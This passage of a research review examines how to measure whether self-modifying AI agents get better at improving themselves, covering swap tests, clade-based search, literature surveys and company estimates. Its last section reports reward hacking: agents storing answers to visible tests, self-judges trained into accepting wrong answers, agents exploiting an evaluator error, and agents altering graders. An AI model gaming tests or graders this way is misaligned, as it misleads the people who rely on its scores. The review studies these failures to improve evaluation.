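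Averaging can hide such problems. When the team averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Presentation | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Result |
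|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Choices about money look more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All the models preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their transitivity scores were between 0.857 and 1, where 1 is perfect. But these scores come from answers averaged over both orders of presentation, so they don't rule out the kind of inconsistency Wasson and colleagues found.

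The same models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This rule requires that adding a third, clearly worse investment not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Llama's high score may partly reflect weak preferences, since its choices responded to returns and risks only about a fortieth as strongly as Gemma's. When a model's preferences are weak, an extra option may have little effect on its odds. A rewrite that weakened an agent's preferences could raise its score in the same way.

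Other studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because models can have real tendencies without having a precise ranking. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that preference cycles became rarer as capability increased. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared series of graded outcomes with a fixed alternative. The models' preferences followed a clear overall trend in 77.2% of these series, but they moved in the right direction at every step only 59.5% of the time on average.

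If a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the usual models of noisy choice predict that it will choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of this rule in every model and dataset it covers, and the inconsistencies are too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. Averaging more answers from such a model would make the estimated ranking more precise, but the model has no single ranking to estimate.

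### Coherent and still wrong

An agent can pass these tests without having good goals. After the chess agent replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, it is indifferent between all outcomes. Its preferences contain no cycles, and nobody can use it as a money pump, because it will not pay to exchange one thing for another. V4, which always prefers more answers to fewer, is also coherent, as is an agent that ranks its options alphabetically.

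In experiments with 20 models, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that the models consistently preferred to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The team estimates that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Even if a model held this preference with perfect consistency, it may serve users badly, because the model could avoid the people who most need an honest answer.

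Coherence tests can therefore reveal one kind of irrationality, but they can't show whether a rewrite reduced the loss. An agent could even raise its coherence score by replacing a complicated goal it pursued imperfectly with a trivial one it pursues perfectly.

These studies tested fixed models and did not compare agents before and after they rewrote themselves. In the closest case, Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and they report that its later choices closely matched the target. The retrained model was better by the new utility function, but whether it was more rational than before depends, as with V4, on which utility function one uses.

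A before-and-after test would give both versions the same pairs of options in both orders and count the cycles in each set of choices before averaging. It would also score both versions' choices by one utility function, fixed in advance. Some of those choices should be about rewriting. For example, the experimenter could offer a rewrite that might help the program solve a few more tasks but would probably break it. If V0 accepts such bad gambles and its successor declines them while still accepting good ones, the successor makes more rational decisions about rewriting, even if it solves no more tasks than V0.

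## Measuring whether the agent has become better at improving itself

An agent that judges rewrites well gains little if it never produces a good one. The improver produces the rewrites, and a version's task score is weak evidence of how well its improver does so. A few measures go beyond the current version by counting the reward that follows a change, the steps still needed to reach the best program, or the scores of a version's descendants.

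### Reward since each change

Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering described the success-story algorithm in 1997. It suits an agent that lives a single life without restarts, collects reward as it goes, and changes itself now and then. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm looks back at all the changes still in force. A change survives only if the agent has earned more reward per step since that change than since any earlier one, and more than since the start of its life. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to step $t$, and the surviving changes happened at steps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$, the condition is

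$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again, until the remaining changes meet it.

Suppose that the total reward is 10 at step 100, 25 at step 200 and 35 at step 300, and that the agent changed itself at steps 100 and 200. At a checkpoint at step 300, the rates are:

| Counting from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
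|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the agent's life | 35 | 300 | 0.117 |
| First change (step 100) | 25 | 200 | 0.125 |
| Second change (step 200) | 10 | 100 | 0.100 |

The rate since the second change is lower than the other two rates, so the algorithm undoes that change. The first change stays, because 0.125 is more than 0.117. Steps spent searching for and testing changes also count, so an agent's rate falls if it spends a long time modifying itself without benefit.

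The algorithm also credits a change with the reward that later changes bring in, so it can recognise when a change has made the agent better at improving itself. Suppose instead that the change at step 100 leaves the reward rate at 0.1 but makes the agent better at finding changes, and that the change it finds at step 200 triples the rate. The total reward is then 10 at step 100, 20 at step 200 and 50 at step 300. At step 300, the average rate is 0.167 since the start, 0.2 since the first change and 0.3 since the second, so the algorithm keeps both changes. But the result depends on when the checkpoints occur. A checkpoint at step 200 would have undone the first change, because the rate since that change would only have equalled the rate since the start.

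The figures would be the same if the second change had nothing to do with the first, so the algorithm can keep a useless change because the next one succeeded. The rate can also rise because the world became easier, or fall because of a run of bad luck. In their *Huxley-Gödel Machine* paper, Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as earlier work and write that it preserves changes "associated with" a higher reward rate. This wording is accurate because the algorithm does not establish that a change caused the higher rate.

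### Steps to the best program

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, scores a program by the expected number of steps it takes to get from that program to the best one through self-improvement, so lower scores are better. There is a finite set of programs, each of which writes other programs with fixed probabilities, and one is the best by some outside standard. At every step, the current program writes a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate has a lower score.

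The definition seems circular, because the number of steps depends on which candidates take over, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circle by starting at the best program and working outwards, always adding the program with the fewest expected steps. The paper's example has four programs:

| Program | Writes P1 | Writes P2 | Writes P3 | Writes P4 | Score (expected steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
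| P1 (best) | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| P2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| P3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| P4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

P2 writes P1 three quarters of the time, so it needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps on average. P3 writes P1 or P2 half the time, so it needs two steps on average to reach one of them. In half of those cases it reaches P2 and needs another 1.33 steps, so its score is 2 + 0.5 × 1.33 = 2.67. P4 needs 1/0.58 = 1.72 steps to write P2, and then 1.33 more. P3 ranks ahead of P4, which can reach P1 only through P2, even though P3 picks its successors at random.

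Performance on ordinary tasks affects these scores only by determining which program is the best. P4 could be much better than P3 at everything except writing successors and still rank last.

Wang simulated the procedure with up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) programs, starting from a program that was equally likely to write any of them. Each doubling of the number of programs added roughly the same number of expected steps. All 100 runs on a set of a million programs reached the best one. Finding it by drawing programs at random would take about a million steps on average.

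Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best. The simulation therefore shows how valuable a perfect score for improvers would be, but doesn't offer a practical way to get one. Almost all of the simulated programs could write between 10 and 100 others, scattered at random over the whole set, so there was usually a short route to the best program. Agents that edit their own code mostly make small changes, and nobody knows whether such short routes exist for them. Wang suggests testing each program on design tasks with checkable results, but leaves open how the procedure would behave if the scores were noisy or biased.

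### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses test results to estimate how promising an agent is as an ancestor. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as

$$\text{CMP}(T, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U\!\left(\arg\max_{a' \in C(a)} \text{Score}(a')\right)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the tree of agents so far, and $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the budget runs out and the search ends. Score is the rule for picking the final agent from that clade, and $U$ is the share of tasks that agent solves. The value is the final agent's performance averaged over all the ways the search might go. It depends on the search method and the remaining budget as well as on $a$, because even an agent that is very good at improving itself can't produce more descendants once the budget is gone.

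Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which rewrites to accept. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses none of the budget, and that each rewrite uses one unit.

The machine estimates an agent's true value by dividing the number of tasks that the agent and its existing descendants have solved by the number they have attempted. In the fictional example, V0 and its three rewrites solve 250 of 400 public tasks, so V0's estimate is 62.5%. On fresh tasks they solve 210 of 400, or 52.5%. The difference comes entirely from V3's memorised answers, so a descendant that exploits the public tasks also inflates its ancestor's estimate.

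To find out what predicts good descendants, the team ran their own system alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which also edits its own code. For each agent in the resulting trees, they recorded the highest task score among its descendants. They then calculated how closely the measure each system uses to guide its search correlated with that score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

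| System and its measure | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring these numbers shows that an agent's own score accounts for about 8–20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance, while the clade estimate accounts for about 39–61%. The team left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, so the estimate did not include the performance it was used to predict.

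The table's comparison is imperfect because each row comes from a different tree of agents. The figures are also weighted towards agents with more test results, and without that weighting the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. In addition, an agent with many descendants has more chances that one of them scores high by luck, and the search gives more descendants to the agents it already favours. Still, a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 only weakly supports the assumption that the best coder is the best parent.

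Searching by clade led the Huxley-Gödel Machine to somewhat better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA found. All three systems started with the same agent and could make 800 attempts at tasks. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% (a difference of two tasks) and SICA's 50.0%, although SICA got stuck in repeated errors before the end. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3% and the final agents scored 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order.

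The reduction in processor time was more striking. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of this reduction comes from running rewrites and tests in parallel, which the clade estimate helps with but is partly better engineering.

In a longer run of 8,000 attempts, the agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the final agent solved 40.1%. This supports a real gain of about 5 percentage points in solving tasks.

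A clade estimate can be high for an agent whose children are no better than it is. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and its three children also solve 60 each. Another solves 50, and its three children solve 58 each. The estimates are 60% and 56%, so the search will tend to favour the first family, even though only the second agent has produced improvements, with each child solving 8 more tasks than it does. Favouring the first family may still be sensible for someone who wants the best final agent soon.

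### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Gains per round are not a reliable measure of an agent's ability to improve itself, because the solver changes along with the improver. If an agent gained 2 points per round early in a run and 6 points per round later, its improver may have become three times as good, or the later solver may have been easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain, measured by an audit, when improver $I$ works on solver $s$ with a fixed budget. The improver has become better for solver $s$ if $g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$. Suppose the solver's state, including any history it records, fully determines the improver at each point in a run. Then each solver appears with only one improver, and the results fit equally well with the choice of improver making no difference and gains depending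 only on the solver. Repeating the run doesn't help, because every repetition pairs each solver with the same improver.

Their example has two solvers, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver at all gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B:

| Improver | Gain from solver A | Gain from solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

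Someone who sees only the observed results will conclude that the later improver gains 0.7 more, even though the two improvers are equally good. Checking that both started from the same score would not reveal the mistake, because A and B have the same score.

Shrinking gains can also be misleading, because they may come from a shortage of unsolved tasks even while the agent gets better at improving itself. An increase in score from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 92% each close a fifth of the gap to 100%.

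The theorem assumes that the improver is a separate part that an experimenter could combine with any solver, and that each solver appears with only one improver. Real runs involve chance, so the same solver might occasionally appear with two different improvers. An experimenter could also learn more by making assumptions about how gains depend on the solver. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted rewrites comes close to the case in the theorem, and more data of the same kind will not show whether the improver has become better.

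### The swap test

A swap test creates the missing combinations. An experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, then audits what each produces.

For the fictional agent, the experimenter would give V0 and V2 each a fresh copy of V0 and eight hours to rewrite it, then test the rewrites on new tasks. Each would need several tries because the results vary by chance. If V0's rewrites solved 53 tasks on average and V2's solved 57, V2 would be the better improver when starting from V0 with eight hours. It might have no advantage when starting from V1 or with a different time limit.

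The result also depends on what the experimenter keeps equal. V2 takes four times as long per task as V0, and if it also takes four times as long to write code, it will finish a quarter as many rewrites in eight hours. V2 could therefore win a test that allows each version ten rewrites but lose one that allows each version eight hours. Chen and colleagues recommend stating which quantity was matched, since equal numbers of proposals can involve very different amounts of computation.

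Researchers more often compare a full run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays frozen. This is a good way to find out whether letting the improver change helps. But after a few rounds the two runs contain different solvers, so a difference in the final scores doesn't show that the later improver would improve the same solver more than the earlier one would.

*Hyperagents* (2026) includes a frozen comparison of this kind and a transfer test, in which agents that evolved on some tasks move to others. As Chen and colleagues point out, the evolved solver moves along with the evolved improver. Good results on the new tasks therefore show that the combination is useful outside the tasks it evolved on, but not how much of the gain comes from the improver, because an evolved solver may be easier for any improver to adapt. To isolate the improver, the experimenter would have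 to attach the original and evolved improvers to the same solver.

### MetaRSI's swap test

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest swap tests so far. The system it describes can change a model's training data, scaffold and weights. A scheduler decides what to work on next. After each round, which can include many such changes, a "meta" agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. In the main experiment, a single open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all of these roles and is also the model the system improves.

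After the first round, the team made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with equal budgets. These are the average gains on sealed test data, in points:

| | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on four benchmarks in round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |

The rewritten improver was ahead on every benchmark, by 1.6 points on command-line tasks, 1.7 on software problems, 2.6 on hard science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics. Because both copies started out the same, the average difference of 2.3 points is good evidence that the rewritten improver was better from that starting point.

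The equal budgets cover only the use of the two improvers. Tan and colleagues account separately for the cost of rewriting one, so the test doesn't show that the rewriting was worth the cost. A developer might have gained as much by spending the same money on more rounds with the original improver. The recursion also stops at the meta agent, which nothing in the system rewrites.

The team continued both versions for five rounds in all. The total gain was 26.2 points with rewriting and 20.7 without it. Tan and colleagues call this compounding because the gap widened every round. However, it widened by 2.3 points in round 2 and by only 0.7 in round 5, when the version with rewriting gained 1.4 points and the other gained 0.7. From round 3 on, the two improvers were also working on different systems, so those rounds are not a swap test. Chen and colleagues would accept a claim of compounding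 only after repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing.

Falling gains don't show that the improver got worse, either. In another experiment, six leading models improved their own scaffolds over three rounds, and their average gains on the command-line tasks were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The final average score was 91.3%, which left little room for further gains. For the two models with the lowest starting scores, the second-round gains were 43% and 63% as large as the first, compared with 26% to 39% for the other four. We would expect this pattern if gains depended more on the room for improvement than on the quality of the improver.

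### STOP's swap test

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP's improvers on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The solver sees strings of ten bits, each labeled according to whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solver has to predict the labels of new strings. The starting improver asks a language model for several better versions of a program and returns the best one.

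After each round of self-improvement, the team gave the new improver the same starting solution and 50 new instances of the puzzle. With GPT-4, the average result over five runs was better after one to three rounds than at the start, but with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral it got worse. The starting improver and the procedure were the same each time, so whether self-improvement helped depended on the language model that wrote the code.

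The team then took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, after four rounds, and compared it with the starting improver on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting solution | After the starting improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between grids of strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
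| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver scored higher every time, by 1.5 to 54 points. During self-improvement, the language model's prompts contained only a template with placeholders for the task, so the model could not have tailored the improver to one puzzle. GPT-4 invented several general search methods, including keeping the best few solutions instead of one. The improver in the table was chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show what a typical run would produce.

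Both STOP and MetaRSI measure an improver by the task scores of what it produces, not by how well it writes the next improver. A swap test could measure that skill directly by having the earlier and later improvers rewrite the same improver, then comparing the two rewrites on a common set of solvers. This would add another layer of runs to an already expensive test, and the result might still be unclear, as it was in AIDE²'s comparison of two improvers.

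### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues searched for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to October 17, 2026. They found 173, of which 114 ran and evaluated an actual improvement loop. In 90 of these, the authors described their own system as recursively self-improving. The survey records what each paper reports:

| Evidence | Papers |
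|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Audits of at least two separate runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Swap test with matched budgets, among papers that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The four papers with matched swap tests include those on STOP and MetaRSI. Three more papers gave an earlier and a later improver the same start but did not report equal budgets. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three made none. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 papers that made a comparison. Most authors who claim a better improver therefore offer some evidence, but it usually doesn't come from comparing earlier and later improvers under matched conditions.

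The same is true of older and better-known systems. Chen and colleagues also examined 20 works that another survey had picked as representative of self-improvement research. Eight claimed to have produced a better improver, but only STOP had a matched swap test.

An AI assistant proposed all the original classifications behind these counts, and people checked only part of them. A human reader classified a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. Another reader then settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174 of them. The assistant was right about 81% of the time.

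Agreement between the assistant and the human varied a lot across the table's three rows. They agreed on 97% of the papers for audited reruns but only 67% for fresh tasks, which is not far above chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for reruns and 0.36 for fresh tasks. Of the 22 papers in the sample that described their own system as recursively self-improving, 45% used fresh tasks and 14% had audited reruns after correction. The survey's figure of 60% for fresh tasks is therefore probably too high.

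The count of swap tests was checked more carefully. An independent reader went through all 43 papers and earlier works that claimed a better improver or seemed to contain a relevant comparison. The reader agreed with the original classification on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and half of the 16 disagreements were only about whether the paper had stated equal budgets. Adding the three papers with unstated budgets would raise the total to 7 of 26, still a minority.

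The survey covers only what papers report, so it may miss tests that teams ran but did not describe. It also misses similar work that never uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Where a paper reports no swap test, its improver may well have improved, but the paper leaves that claim untested.

### Estimates from AI companies

AI companies also use their models to build better models, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

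This figure shows who leads the work but does not directly measure how fast it goes or how much it achieves. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and the company adds 35 minor ones led by AI. The AI's share rises from zero to 26%, although people do as much as before and the extra projects may achieve little. The share would also be 26% if the AI instead took over 26 of the original 100 projects and did them ten times as fast.

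In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent's success rate on the tasks people give it depends on which tasks they choose. If an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise its overall rate from 23% to 46% without any change in the agent. The rate can also understate progress, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

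Both companies report large increases within months, and it would be surprising if better AI explained none of them. But these figures measure how much AI contributes to research, not whether each generation of models makes the next improvement easier to achieve. The staff, computing power, software and research problems all changed along with the models, so the difficulty in Chen and colleagues' theorem arises here on the scale of a whole company. In a swap test, comparable teams would work with the same codebase, budget and research goal, some using an older model and others a newer one. METR did something similar for a single eight-hour task in its pilot study with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Building a new frontier model twice for this comparison would be enormously expensive, so companies are more likely to run it on smaller models or individual steps of development.

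## Score gaming and agents that change their own judge

Even a careful swap test gives the wrong result if the grader makes mistakes. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a language model or a person. In each case, an agent's score can rise without real improvement in three ways:

- The agent exploits a fixed score. It finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, as V3 did by memorising answers to the public tasks.
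- The audit shares the grader's bias. The agent learns to produce answers that the grader overrates, and the audit overrates them too.
- The agent alters the grader, so that the same work earns a higher score.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types, all of which can affect a self-modifying agent:

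| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains errors, so picking the highest score also picks a favourable error | A loop keeps the luckiest of 99 equally good rewrites |
| Extremal | The score matches quality in the usual range but not at the extremes | A loop rewards shorter code until the agent starts leaving out necessary checks |
| Causal | The score and quality have a common cause, so raising the score does not raise quality | Careful versions write many tests, so a loop rewards the number of tests and gets pointless ones |
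| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal works to get a high score | An improver that gets a reward for each accepted change learns which wrong answers the grader accepts |

### Good test results, broken programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible test results overstate the quality of a coding agent's work. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a complete program from a written specification. The programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run one set of tests, each checking a single feature. A second, hidden set tests the features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test requires a query that does both.

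The specification already calls for these combinations, and for every task the team has a reference program that passes both sets. The reward hacking gap is then

$$\Delta = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}.$$

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores. The worst gaps were in large programs, where the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, but program size predicts the gap only loosely ($R^2$ of 0.21).

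Four programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler that stored answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database whose features did not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

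The same search produced the first two compilers. It kept whichever program passed the largest number of visible tests, so it chose the compiler that could not compile anything new.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the large gaps came from programs like the database, where each feature worked alone but not in combination. A human programmer doing honest but poor work could produce the same result, so the gap measures how misleading the visible score is, not how often agents cheat. The supervised compiler supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision and without using SpecBench. It failed hidden tests mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the test suite used to develop it contained only valid ones.

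A small gap isn't necessarily a good result either. Some agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all, so experimenters should always report the hidden score alongside the gap.

Neither longer searches nor more visible tests reliably solved the problem. With added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points.

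An earlier study by the same team, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, looked at agents that try to improve one program over 100 steps. It covered 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench. For kernels, the visible measure was speed in isolation and the hidden measure was speed in training a whole model, as in the later kernel test of AIDE². For ALE-Bench, the agent saw its results on some test cases, and the hidden measure used the full set.

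In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible measure improved but the hidden one did not. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 after 100.

These rates are too broad because they count every missing real gain as reward hacking. If a kernel accounts for 1% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast saves at most half a percent of that time, which can be lost in the noise. The kernel is still faster, and the agent hasn't gamed the score. The rate also depends on the agent, and Srikanth and colleagues found that it fell over the course of AIDE²'s run.

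The team also asked agents to review their own history for signs of reward hacking. A review after every apparent improvement reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Self-review is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are in self-improvement research. Chen and colleagues surveyed 114 studies, 24 of which reported at least one development gain that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. Most studies do not report the pairs of scores that would reveal a discrepancy.

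### A bias that the audit shares

New tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. Chen and colleagues work out how much of a false gain survives in such an audit. They split the development error into a systematic bias $b(c)$, such as a preference for long or confident answers, and random noise $\varepsilon(c)$. The development score of version $c$ is then

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c),$$

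where $u(c)$ is its true ability. The audit gives the same version a score of

$$a(c) = u(c) + \lambda b(c) + \xi(c).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the bias that the audit's grader shares with the development grader, and $\xi(c)$ is the audit's own noise. The value of $\lambda$ is 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way, and 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to the bias.

To get the audited gain, subtract the starting version's audit score from the final version's. The noise averages zero for every version that the loop could select, so it drops out:

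$$\mathbb{E}[\text{audited gain}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{true gain}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b(\text{final}) - b(\text{start})].$$

The rise in $b$ is the false part of the development gain, and the audit inherits a fraction $\lambda$ of it.

Suppose V0 answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, but a lenient judge accepts 55 of its answers. After many rewrites, the final version answers 52 correctly and the judge accepts 77. The true gain is 2 points. The bias has risen from 5 to 25 points, so the development gain of 22 points includes 20 false ones. Ignoring noise, audits with different graders would report:

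| Share of the bias in the audit ($\lambda$) | Audited gain (points) | False part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 20 |

A larger audit would reduce the noise but not the false part of the measured gain, which comes only from a change in the judge's bias between versions. If the judge had overrated both versions by 5 points, its estimate of the gain would have been right.

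Estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as expert answers. In the example, checking both versions by hand gives the true gain of 2 points. If the audit reported 12, then $\lambda$ is $(12-2)/(22-2) = 0.5$. The formula simplifies by using one number to describe how two graders' errors are related, when they might share a preference for confident answers but not for long ones.

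### A judge that accepted 94% when 20% were right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an extreme example. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also compared the model's answers with the correct ones, but did not use this comparison in training.

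After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers had slipped from 21% to 20%. The training had made the wrong answers more convincing. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, although the training had not used them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise relative to the original judge's |
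|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% | 0.45 |

A wrong answer has a true score of zero, so accepting one is always an error, and the last column roughly estimates $\lambda$. A judge from a different company is still not independent, since about a third of the false gain appeared even when Llama was the judge.

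The gap between acceptance and accuracy was large partly because Zhou made the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, since those are the only ones a judge can wrongly accept. When the model was allowed to reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. An agent that judges itself is therefore most exposed to this problem on tasks where it usually fails, which are also the tasks where it most needs to improve.

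The problem can arise without training. In another experiment, a model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem, and Zhou kept the one that the model's own judge rated highest. Compared with taking one program at random, this raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%, but it widened the gap between the acceptance rate and the pass rate on real tests from 20 percentage points to 59. A loop that never changes its model's weights could go wrong in the same way, because it also selects by score.

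Making the judge commit to its own answer helped. When Zhou asked it to recompute each solution as a check, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and the two answers are easy to compare. The same rule slightly widened the gap for the smallest judge, which got most of the coding problems wrong itself.

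### 123 rounds and no condiments on the shelf

A grader that runs in a physics simulator can also be biased. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a project in which coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. A change to a skill had to fix a recorded failure and then pass further tests, which could include new scenes and a task the agents never saw. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the target task.

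One cause was an error in the evaluator. For much of the run, it treated everything within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot at the edge of that range. Hundreds of recorded successes are within a millimetre of the limit, but the arm then failed to reach the object. Wang does not consider this deliberate cheating, since the agents did what the evaluator rewarded. Testing the skill in new scenes would not have exposed the error as long as the evaluator used the same sphere.

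But some of the improvements were real and still made no difference to the task. If a change raises the success rate of one step by $\Delta p$, the success rate of the whole task rises by

$$\Delta S = P(\text{reaching the step}) \times \Delta p \times P(\text{finishing after it}).$$

Suppose the robot reaches the point of trying to grasp the bottle in 10% of its attempts, and completes the rest of the task after 5% of successful grasps. Doubling the grasp success rate from 40% to 80% then raises the task success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a change to notice with four attempts per round. One new grasping skill did better than the old one in repeated trials on unseen scenes, but the robot still didn't complete any task in the next five rounds.

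The reverse happened on an easier task, where most of the recorded successes were accidents in which the robot dropped an object and it landed in the sink. An evaluator that checks only the final result would have credited these to the robot's program.

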